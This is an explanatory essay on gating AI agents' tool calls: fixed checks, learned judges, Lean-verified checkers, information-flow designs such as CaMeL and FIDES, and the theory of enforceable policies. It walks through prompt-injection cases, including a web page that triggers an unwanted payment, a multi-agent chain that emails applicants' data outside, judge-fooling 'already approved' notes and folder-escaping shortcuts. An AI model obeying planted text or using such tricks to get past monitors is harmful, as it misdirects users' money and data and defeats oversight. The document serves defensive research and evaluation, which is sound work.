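1  if a customer's message is exactly "compensation"  -> ALLOW
2  otherwise                                          -> BLOCK
```

The gate can decide every case, but its decisions don't always match the original rule.

| Situation | Original rule | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| The customer types only "compensation", unprompted | Permits it | Allows it |
| The customer writes "I want compensation for the delay" | Permits it | Blocks it |
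| The customer asks for "a voucher for my trouble" | Permits it | Blocks it |
| The agent suggests compensation and the customer replies "compensation" | Forbids it | Allows it |
| The agent promises $100 but doesn't call the tool | Forbids it | Never runs |

A looser test, such as whether a message contains the word, would fix the second case. But it would allow a payment after "I don't want compensation, I want my suitcase". A longer list of words would help with the third case but cause more mistakes of this kind.

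The last two cases are harder to fix. The original rule depends on who raises the subject, which the gate doesn't check. The rule also covers what the agent says, but the gate controls only payments. A customer who has been promised $100 may expect to get it whether or not the tool runs.

The gate guarantees that the airline sends no payment until a customer has sent that exact word, but it also makes the airline refuse many customers who have asked properly. The agent could tell customers which word to type, but telling someone who hasn't asked would break the original rule. Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how much the airline loses through unwanted payments and how much trouble the refusals cause.

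### Adding a learned judge

A language model can recognise that "a voucher for my trouble" is a request for compensation, so using one as a judge alongside fixed checks could fill some of the gaps. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this combination in a system called JevAct. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into code and a list of yes/no questions. The code checks facts in the records, such as the hours since booking. A smaller model, Kev-27B, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling.

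Kev-27B gives a probability for each answer. JevAct treats a requirement as broken only if the probability that the agent met it is 5% or less. It then returns the proposed change to the agent with an explanation.

| Checks on GPT-4.1 at the airline desk | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Learned judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |
| Every change returned once, without checking it | 50.0% |

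Most of the gain came from the code. The judge added another 4 points, or two tasks out of 50 in a single run. The last row shows a test of whether agents improve simply because they get a second chance. GPT-4.1 didn't, but another model, gpt-oss-120b, did. When JevAct returned every change without checking it, gpt-oss-120b's rate of completing a task in all three runs rose from 32% to 42%, the same gain as with the full system. Researchers who compare only "gate" with "no gate" could mistake this effect for the benefit of the rules.

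On its own, the judge rarely flagged a correct change but missed most of the wrong ones. In a test on 260 labelled airline changes, it flagged 32 of the 101 wrong changes and two of the 159 correct ones. Of the wrong changes, 42 violated nothing the questions checked, because the questions came from the policy and not from the customer's request. For example, booking a permitted flight on the wrong day breaks no airline rule.

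The generated code also needed an audit because it made mistakes, such as treating an error message as a customer's record. After a language model reviewed the code's alarms and corrected its mistakes, the share of correct changes that the code flagged fell from 11.3% to 1.4%.

JevAct also doesn't guarantee a hard block. After returning a change twice, it lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked so it can't trap the agent in a loop.

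JevAct returned fewer changes for newer models, averaging 0.39 per conversation for GPT-4.1, 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 for Qwen3.8-27B. With JevAct, GPT-4.1's rate of completing an airline task in all three runs rose from 36% to 46%, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4 points and Qwen3.8-27B gained 2. Two of the six models tested did slightly worse with JevAct.

The strongest evidence for the judge comes from τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where agents often hand the customer to a human too soon. JevAct keeps a checklist of remedies, and the judge decides from the conversation which ones the agent has tried or ruled out. The judge must be careful not to assume, for example, that the customer isn't travelling when nobody has asked. All eight models did better with JevAct, and the share of tasks that Opus 4.6 completed in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the telecom gain disappeared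 when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was for earlier judges. *Think Before You Act* estimates that Kev-27B costs $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answers the same questions.

### Proving that the checker follows its rules

Other researchers have tried to make fixed checks more trustworthy instead of more flexible. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the enforceable parts of the airline, retail and telecom policies as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the checker allows a call only when the rules, read as statements of formal logic, permit it.

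LEANGUARD fails closed, and the proof covers missing data. Line 2 of the seven-line cancellation gate blocks a cancellation if any segment of the reservation has the status "flown". If a segment had no status, line 2 alone would not block the cancellation, and the gate would move on to the grounds for allowing it. LEANGUARD instead treats the missing status as an error and refuses the cancellation.

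Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 of 1,390 conversations without the checker, and none with it.

| Response to a forbidden call | Success |
|---|---|
| No checker, so the call runs | 72.7% |
| Refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |
| Refusal without a reason | 68.9% |

The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% could be chance, but the drop to 68.9% probably isn't. Agents that received no reason often tried the same call again. Across both kinds of refusal, the checker stopped 1,702 calls, but many were repeats or calls to tools the agent didn't have. Forbidden changes occurred in only 2% of the unguarded conversations, so preventing them could raise the success rate only slightly. This helps explain why the checker didn't produce a gain like the one at the airline desk with gpt-4o-mini.

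A Lean program can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the policy permits the corrected call, but not that the customer wants it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded conversations, so nobody knows how much it would help a working agent.

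The proof does not establish that the 45 rules match the company's policy, that the records are accurate, or that every change passes through the checker. Two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and those two accounted for 164 of the stopped calls. The proof also does not cover the step that turns a customer's words into a record of consent, which a language model simulated in the tests and sometimes got wrong.

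The mistakes in the baggage and retail gates were errors in the rules themselves, so a proof like LEANGUARD's would not have found them. The audit of blocked calls found the baggage error using only a list of the calls and the right answers. Proof seems most useful when the rules are complicated enough for the checking code to contain subtle errors, or when a single forbidden action would do serious harm.

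Sankar and colleagues also ran LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark that includes attempts to manipulate the agent. They let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks through the user's own messages fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In DTap's telecom tasks, which rarely require changing data, success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

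## Agents that read hostile text: checking where an instruction came from

In the airline tests, customers could mislead an agent, but it was there to serve them. An agent that reads emails, web pages or shared documents also takes in text from strangers. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such text so that the agent acts for them. The agent may then propose an action that satisfies every rule the airline gates could check.

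### A payment that nobody ordered

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that can send emails and transfer money, under a rule that caps the total it may send to any one recipient in a day. A gate can enforce this with a running total for each recipient, much as a broker's gate keeps one for each customer. Suppose the cap is $500. On Monday the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber. On Tuesday she asks it to summarise a web page, and an instruction planted on the page leads it to propose another payment. The gate receives these calls:

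```
Monday:   transfer(to = account A, amount = $180)
Tuesday:  transfer(to = account B, amount = $180)
```

Both payments are well formed and within the cap, so the gate allows them. They differ in how they came about, but neither the call nor the record of past transfers includes that information.

An agent that reads hostile text needs a precondition about provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. For a payment, the precondition might be that the decision to pay and the choice of recipient both came from the user. A list of approved recipients is a partial substitute. It would block unwanted payments to anyone not on the list, but it would also block a payment the user requested to a new plumber, and it would allow unwanted payments to anyone already on the list.

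The agent can't reliably report where an instruction came from, because the model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. Training a model to resist planted instructions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, in which attacks on a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred.

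### How CaMeL follows a value to its source

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the record of provenance outside the models. It develops Willison's earlier idea of giving planning and reading to separate models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, then writes a short Python program to carry out the request. It never reads untrusted text.
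- A reading model extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return an answer to the program.
- An interpreter runs the program. It records the source of every value, along with who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call.

The interpreter is the gate. In this invented example, a user writes, "Pay the latest invoice from Harbour Supplies and forward it to Ana." The planning model produces:

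```
1  mail    = find_email(from = "Harbour Supplies", about = "invoice")
2  amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due?", mail, answer = number)
3  account = saved_payee("Harbour Supplies")
4  transfer(to = account, amount = amount)
5  send_email(to = "Ana", body = mail)
```

The transfer policy requires the recipient to come from the user or her saved payees, and limits any amount taken from an email to $500. The email policy requires the recipient to come from the user.

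Suppose someone has added text to the invoice that tells the assistant to pay a different account and to send the user's other emails to a stranger. The planning model wrote the program before anything opened the invoice, so no line sends those emails, and the planted text can't add one. The text may mislead the reading model in line 2, but the program accepts only a number from that model. The interpreter then checks the two calls that have outside effects.

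| Call | Value | Recorded source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 4 | Harbour's account | Saved payees | Allow |
| Line 4 | $420 | Invoice email | Allow, since it is below $500 |
| Line 5 | "Ana" | User's request | Allow |

If Harbour were a new supplier, the planning model might have written line 3 to read the account number from the invoice. The interpreter would then record the email as the number's source and either block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it. Copying or reformatting the number wouldn't help the attacker, because a value calculated from untrusted data carries the same label as that data.

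The planted text can still do some damage. For example, it might cause the reading model to return $490 instead of $420. The interpreter would allow the overpayment, but the money would go to the real supplier.

### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, versus 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

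A drop of seven percentage points is modest, but later work suggests that its size depends heavily on the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the number it completed. A likely reason is that many of these tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. When a user writes "pay the bill in this file", she intends the recipient and the amount to come from the file, but the interpreter tracks only that both came from an untrusted source.

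Computing costs can also be much higher outside AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a desktop computer, using 17 tasks with up to five attempts at each. The models' output rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 tokens to 456,105. The planning model accounted for most of the cost, which was still only $5.40 in total.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL does not aim to prevent some harms. A planted passage can make the reading model produce a misleading summary, and the user may act on it without any tool call reaching the interpreter. The labels are also wrong if the user pastes a stranger's text into her request, because CaMeL treats everything in her request as trusted.

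Secrets can leak without any forbidden value reaching a tool. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels, and Garby and colleagues describe a gap of a kind programmers have known about for decades. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so it still treats the unchanged variable as public. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether a policy stopped a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated runs can reveal more.

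They built an alternative in which every value carries a label throughout, and proved in Lean that its tracking is sound. The proof allows for a small leak, because whether a program finishes can reveal some information. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

The most important gap researchers reported in 2026 appears when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction.

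1. The database agent returned the records, planted text included. Its planning model never read them.
2. The coordinator's reading model summarised the records. The coordinator still treated the summary as untrusted.
3. The coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction, and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

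Every agent followed its own rules, but the "untrusted" label disappeared when the text passed from one agent to the next. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data.

In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the repair. The gap is therefore real, but the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited it. The repair reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies, so the figures cover attempts to change what the agents do, not attempts to corrupt the data they use.

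*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of replaying a fixed list, recorded attack success rates below 5% against CaMeL.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If it does read the text, everything it proposes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy can then forbid actions such as bank transfers. A separate model can also answer a fixed question about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept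 a yes or no answer drawn from an untrusted email, because the answer is too short to contain a planted instruction. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack, excluding three that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

Their results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, show the cost in tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
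|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. The exception was the travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

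Progent applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the powers its task requires. Its rules specify which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, and ordinary code checks each call against them. For a request to pay Harbour Supplies, a rule might allow transfers only to Harbour's account. Progent can run in front of an existing agent without changes to it, whereas CaMeL requires a rewrite. But Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so it would allow an unwanted payment to Harbour. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the designers' own tests, Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. By default, a language model writes the rules and can widen them as the agent works, so an attacker can try to manipulate the model into widening them, even though the check itself is fixed code.

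### Signed records and deletion tokens

Another approach is to require proof of authority that a model cannot produce. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested two gates around an agent that could delete files. One gate admitted a record to the agent's memory only if the record was recent, had not been used before, and had a valid signature, which is a code calculated from the record and a secret key. The other gate ran a deletion only if the surrounding software held an unexpired token for that folder. The model never received the token, so it could not leak it, whereas the agent at PocketOS could have leaked the token it found.

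Leong ran 1,350 trials using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the main results:

| Situation | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, reused, expired or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected before the model was called |
| Signed record with a hostile request, no token | 150 | No deletions |
| Signed record with a hostile request, target outside the token's folder | 108 | No deletions |
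| Signed record with a hostile request, target inside the token's folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 |
| Deletion that the owner had approved | 150 | Carried out in 120 |

In 36 of the 108 trials with a target outside the permitted folder, the request used a shortcut inside the folder that led out of it. The models attempted 34 such deletions. A check of only the written file path would have allowed all 34. Leong's gate blocked them because it followed the shortcut and checked the file's real location.

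The 31 deletions inside the folder happened in trials where a legitimate service had signed a record containing an attacker's words. Computer scientists call such a service a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Both gates worked as designed, since the signature correctly identified the service and the token covered the folder, but neither could check whether the owner wanted the files deleted.

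The agents missed 30 approved deletions, mostly because of a limit on how much text the model could write. With a higher limit, they carried out 144 of the 150, but the hostile deletions also rose, to 36 of 42. Leong's October revision withdraws the main interpretation of an earlier version and doesn't include code or data, so others can't yet check the results directly.

### When 0% follows from the design

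The 750 rejections came from trials that, as Leong says, tested whether the code works correctly. They don't measure how well the gate would withstand a determined attacker. No model took part. The code recalculates each signature and refuses any record that doesn't match, so only a programming error could have produced a different result.

Such tests are still worth running. In a separate set of 473 attacks, Leong found that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check, because its calculated age was negative and therefore below the limit. But only 33 of the attacks tested the gate. The other 440 never reached it, and the results list them as unsuccessful by construction.

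*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a more striking 0%. Uchibeke's company, APort, runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize at the hardest level. Before each transfer, a gate checks a signed "passport" that lists what the agent may do and how much it may spend. The median check takes 53 milliseconds.

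| Level | Policy | Attempts | Successful | Gate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Any recipient, high limits | 788 | 588 (74.6%) | 581 allowed, 5 denied |
| Tier 5 | No permitted operations, $0 limit | 879 | 0 | All 1,911 denied |

The gate at Tier 1 allowed almost everything, so the results there are useful evidence that people can often persuade the model. The zero at Tier 5 follows from its policy, because an agent with no permitted operations and a limit of $0 can't transfer money for an attacker or anyone else. Uchibeke elsewhere describes Tier 5 as permitting transfers to approved recipients within a limit. That would make the result more meaningful, but the denial of every request fits the stricter description better.

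The contest also tests a different threat from planted text, because the attackers are the agent's own users. CaMeL would treat their messages as trusted. A spending limit or a list of allowed recipients applies no matter who is asking, which is a reason to check the form of an action as well as its source.

### What a test should measure

A gate that refuses every action stops all attacks but also blocks all legitimate work, so a test has to report both attacks stopped and work completed under the same policy. For the banking contest, a better policy might allow up to $100 to three saved payees. Testers could then count how many ordinary payments went through and how many attackers obtained a payment the user didn't want. The most important attacks would stay within the policy, such as an unwanted $90 payment to a saved payee. Leong's 42 trials inside the permitted folder were a test of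 this kind.

The testers also need an independent record of what happened. Leong compared the files before and after each trial instead of relying on the gate's log, and the results matched the log in all 600 trials that reached a model.

Attackers should know how the defence works and be able to adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences that train the model or filter its text. Most had reported success rates near zero against fixed lists of attacks, but adaptive attackers broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Gates that mediate actions have had far less testing of this sort. Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring four things:

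- how often adaptive attacks succeed
- how much legitimate work the agent still completes
- how often it asks the user for approval
- how much extra computing the gate requires.

They then tried this on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They also wrote an attack aimed at the model that maintains Progent's rules, presenting the hostile action as routine and already approved. It succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey. The test used only eight tasks in each of three settings, and in one setting no attack succeeded even without a defence. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

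### Who writes the policies

The main practical objection is that someone must decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with data from them. Few people who ask an assistant to pay a bill will want to write those rules first. In these studies, none of the policies came from ordinary users.

| Test | Who set the policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The researchers | No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks |
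| Progent rerun | A small language model | Tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% |
| Multi-CaMeL | Nobody | The researchers considered any choice arbitrary |
| Banking contest | The vendor, by hand | The strictest policy refused every transfer |

The FIDES results partly answer the objection, since three general policies were enough for all four AgentDojo settings. But a policy about untrusted data only works if somebody has labelled the data correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline for research, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so the gate fails open if somebody forgets a label.

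Language models could write the rules instead. Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model to write Progent's rules as to act as the agent, and the system needed about 15 times as many model calls. More capable models should do better. Uchibeke cites ceLLMate, a system for agents that use web browsers, in which leading models chose the right policy more than 94% of the time. At that rate, up to one task in 17 could still run under the wrong policy. The model that misread one clause and locked every customer out of the airline desk was also translating a written policy. Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark with more realistic tasks, on which both CaMeL and Progent blocked too much and assigning suitable policies was a problem.

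Developers don't always welcome ready-made rules either. According to an industry survey that Uchibeke cites, 27.2% of engineering teams had stopped using their agent software's authorisation features and written their own checks into the code.

It is probably best for whoever provides a tool to write its policy once. A bank already knows that an account number from an email deserves more suspicion than one from a customer's saved payees, and it can apply that rule to every agent that calls its transfer tool. Garby and colleagues also put the label checks inside the tools, so every program that calls them goes through the same checks. The user would then decide only the exceptions, such as a first payment to a new supplier. The request for her approval should show that the account number came from an email, so that she knows to check it with the supplier.

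## What a gate can enforce in principle

There are some rules that no gate can enforce, however carefully they are written. Computer scientists and control engineers have proved where several of these limits lie. Others are harder to state exactly because they concern how closely written conditions can match the world.

### Rules that break at a definite moment

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it if it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor may keep a record of everything the program has done, but it has no information about what the program will do next. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules whose every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be put right afterwards. "Never cancel a part-flown ticket" is a safety property because the violation is complete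 once the cancellation runs.

Let P be the set of action sequences that a rule accepts. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no sequence in P begins with.

The argument depends on what the monitor knows.

1. It judges one run of the program at a time, so each run must satisfy or break the rule by itself.
2. It can't count on the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step might have repaired it, because the program could end before that step.
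3. It must stop a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it never stops it.

Schneider found that letting a gate refuse one action while the program continues does not extend the set of rules it can enforce.

| Rule | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users may open only the files on their list | Yes | The first wrong opening breaks it |
| Nobody waits forever for the printer | No | However long someone has waited, the printer may be free next |
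| Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer | Yes | The 61st second breaks it |

The last rule shows that a monitor can't enforce every safety property. A monitor can stop a program, but it can't prevent the 61st second from arriving. Schneider notes that it could enforce a limit counted in program steps, because it can prevent the next step. A gate that only permits or blocks commands also can't make an action happen, so it couldn't guarantee that an aircraft's spoilers rise within two seconds of touchdown.

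### Every payment followed by a confirmation

Suppose a company requires every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. Ray uses this example to prove that no gate on irreversible actions can enforce the rule without also blocking proper payments. If the gate blocks a payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't reverse the payment. The rule would then be broken, but at no particular moment, because the confirmation could always still arrive later.

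A monitor with more powers can enforce more policies. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can hold back an action, release it later, or insert an action the program never proposed. Its example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer pays for three apples first, the monitor holds back the payment while she looks around. When she takes three apples, it releases both actions together. If she takes apples and does anything other than pay for them next, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Outside observers therefore see either a complete sale or no sale.

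The same method works for the confirmation rule, provided the payment can wait. The monitor holds the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then lets both through. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for programs that always end, such a monitor can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single run, by holding everything back until the actions so far satisfy the rule. But if each action has to take effect before the program proposes the next one, and the program could propose anything, the monitor's extra powers don't help and it can enforce only safety properties.

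Programs that may run forever cause another difficulty. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker considered the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program might open files 1 and 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, open file 4, and so on forever. It obeys the rule because it eventually closes each file. But at least one file is always open after the start, so a monitor that holds back the program's actions until no files are open would hold them back forever.

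Some actions can't wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. If the monitor only pretends to send the email, no reply will come. The confirmation rule has the same problem if the confirmation is a supplier's receipt, because the supplier won't issue one until the money arrives.

A company can usually replace such a rule with a similar one that a gate can enforce. It could require the confirmation before the payment, if the confirmation doesn't depend on the money. It could also forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which limits the company to one unconfirmed payment at a time. Or it could pay into an escrow account, where a third party holds the money until the confirmation arrives.

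### Personal data, a daily cap and revoked access

Ray worked out what these limits mean for agents that call tools. The assistant with the daily cap on transfers has two other rules, and all three are safety properties.

| Rule | What the gate must remember | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list | The list | Whether the text contains personal data |
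| Never send one recipient more than a set amount in a day | A total for each recipient and day | The amount, the recipient and a reliable date |
| After the user revokes access, send nothing more | Whether she has revoked it | Her instruction to revoke |

For Ray, enforcing a rule means that the gate never lets a violation through and never blocks or changes anything in a run that obeys the rule. If every fact the gate uses is correct, a deterministic gate can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it has enough memory to tell acceptable histories from unacceptable ones, leaving aside rules that no run could satisfy. The gate tracks the history and blocks an action only if that action would complete a violation. Letting the gate replace an action with a safer one or make random decisions does not add to the properties it can enforce.

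The result is reassuring for caps and revocation, which depend on facts held in simple records. It would not have covered the Washington Metro's speed limits, because they relied on false information from a track circuit.

### What a fallible judge costs

No simple record shows whether an email contains personal data, so the gate needs a trained model to judge, and that model can be wrong. The same applies to many of the rules outside the 74% that Hong and colleagues thought fixed checks could enforce.

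Suppose a judge gives each email one of four scores. The table below shows the scores for a large set of test emails that people have also checked by hand. The last two columns give the errors if the gate blocks emails with that row's score or higher. A miss is a false permit.

| Score | Share of emails with personal data | Share of harmless emails | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
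| High | 30% | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Low | 5% | 70% | 0% | 100% |

The company can choose any row, but it can't have 5% misses with 10% false blocks. For each score, the share of violating emails that get it divided by the share of harmless emails that get it gives a ratio, here 25, 3.75, 0.75 and 0.07. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that blocking the scores with the highest ratios first stops the most violations for each harmless email blocked. A gate that blocked "very high" and "medium" but let "high" through would miss 35% of violations and wrongly block 22% of harmless emails, which is worse on both counts than blocking "high" and above.

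A gate can reach error rates between those in the rows by deciding some cases at random, but it is then no longer deterministic. If it blocks all emails rated "high" and above, plus a random two-thirds of those rated "medium", it misses 10% and wrongly blocks about 23%. Ray shows that no rule or combination of rules can improve on this trade-off without better information, such as that from a judge that also reads the attachment.

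Small miss rates also add up over repeated attempts. If someone tries to send 20 emails containing personal data and the gate misses 5% of them independently, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the gate would have to miss only about 0.26% of violating emails. With this judge, a gate that strict would also block about 96% of harmless emails.

Ray tested 23 judge models on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them hostile. A calibration method chose each judge's threshold to keep the miss rate below a target. At a target of 5%, the chosen thresholds made the gate block everything, whichever judge it used. This probably reflects the size of the test more than the quality of the judges. The method adds one imaginary miss as a safety margin, and half of the 35 hostile instructions is only 17 or 18 examples, so even a perfect judge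 would have a calculated miss rate of at least 1/19, or 5.3%. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Google's small Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the hostile instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

An attacker can also change what the judge reads. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold fixed, eight of 11 judges then missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of the hostile instructions. A threshold calibrated on ordinary violations therefore gives no guarantee against text written to fool the judge.

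### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

The table assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect which emails arrive, but an agent reacts to a refusal. Suppose two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a judge is equally accurate on both. After a refusal, one agent gives up and the other tries a different forbidden action. The gate has to stop the second agent twice, so the gate has another chance to miss a violation or block something harmless. Nobody could predict this from logs recorded without the gate, because they contain no refusals. Ray proves that no statistical method can recover the missing information from such logs and the judge's scores alone.

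To measure this effect, Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and again with each of two gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The lenient gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. The strict gate's reduction is too large to be explained by chance, but that gate refused most of what the agent proposed.

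In a separate comparison on 389 matching tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that refusals can cause new problems for an agent. If the agent's answers vary from run to run, some of these cases could be ordinary variation. Either way, a developer has to test a gate by running the agent with it, as in the customer-service experiments.

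### Two histories with the same readings

Better judges and more careful rules don't help if the gate lacks the information to distinguish permitted cases from forbidden ones. Engineers studied this problem in supervisory control theory, which describes a machine as a sequence of events and adds a supervisor that can prevent some of them. Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) concerns supervisors that can't detect every event. Roughly, a rule is observable if it never requires different decisions about the next action after two histories that give the supervisor the same readings.

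Suppose a factory robot works inside a fenced cell with one door, and may start only if the door is closed and nobody is inside. A switch on the door signals each opening and closing to the gate, but nothing detects a worker walking in or out.

| State | Door | Worker | Reading | May the robot start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | Outside | "Closed" | Yes |
| B | Open | Outside | "Open" | No |
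| C | Open | Inside | "Open" | No |
| D | Closed | Inside | "Closed" | No |

Now compare two histories that begin in state A.

1. The door opens and closes. The cell is back in state A, and the robot may start.
2. The door opens, a worker walks in, and the door closes behind her. The cell is in state D, and the robot must not start.

In both cases the gate receives "open" and then "closed". Any rule it applies depends only on those readings, so it must give the same answer both times. If the answer is "allow", the robot can hit the worker. If it is "block", nobody can restart the robot after the door has opened once. More computing power would not change this, and a random choice would only divide the mistakes between the two cases.

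States B and C also give the same reading, but this does no harm because both require the robot to stay still. A gate only needs to distinguish states that call for different decisions.

Memory can sometimes supply the missing information, as earlier track-circuit readings could have done at Fort Totten. If the gate's record shows that the door has stayed shut since the cell was last known to be empty, the gate can safely allow a start. But once the door has opened and closed, the full sequence of readings is the same whether or not someone is inside, so the factory needs another source of information. It could require the worker to take the robot's starting key into the cell with her. The gate could then check whether the key was back in its slot, although a worker who left it there when she went in would defeat the measure.

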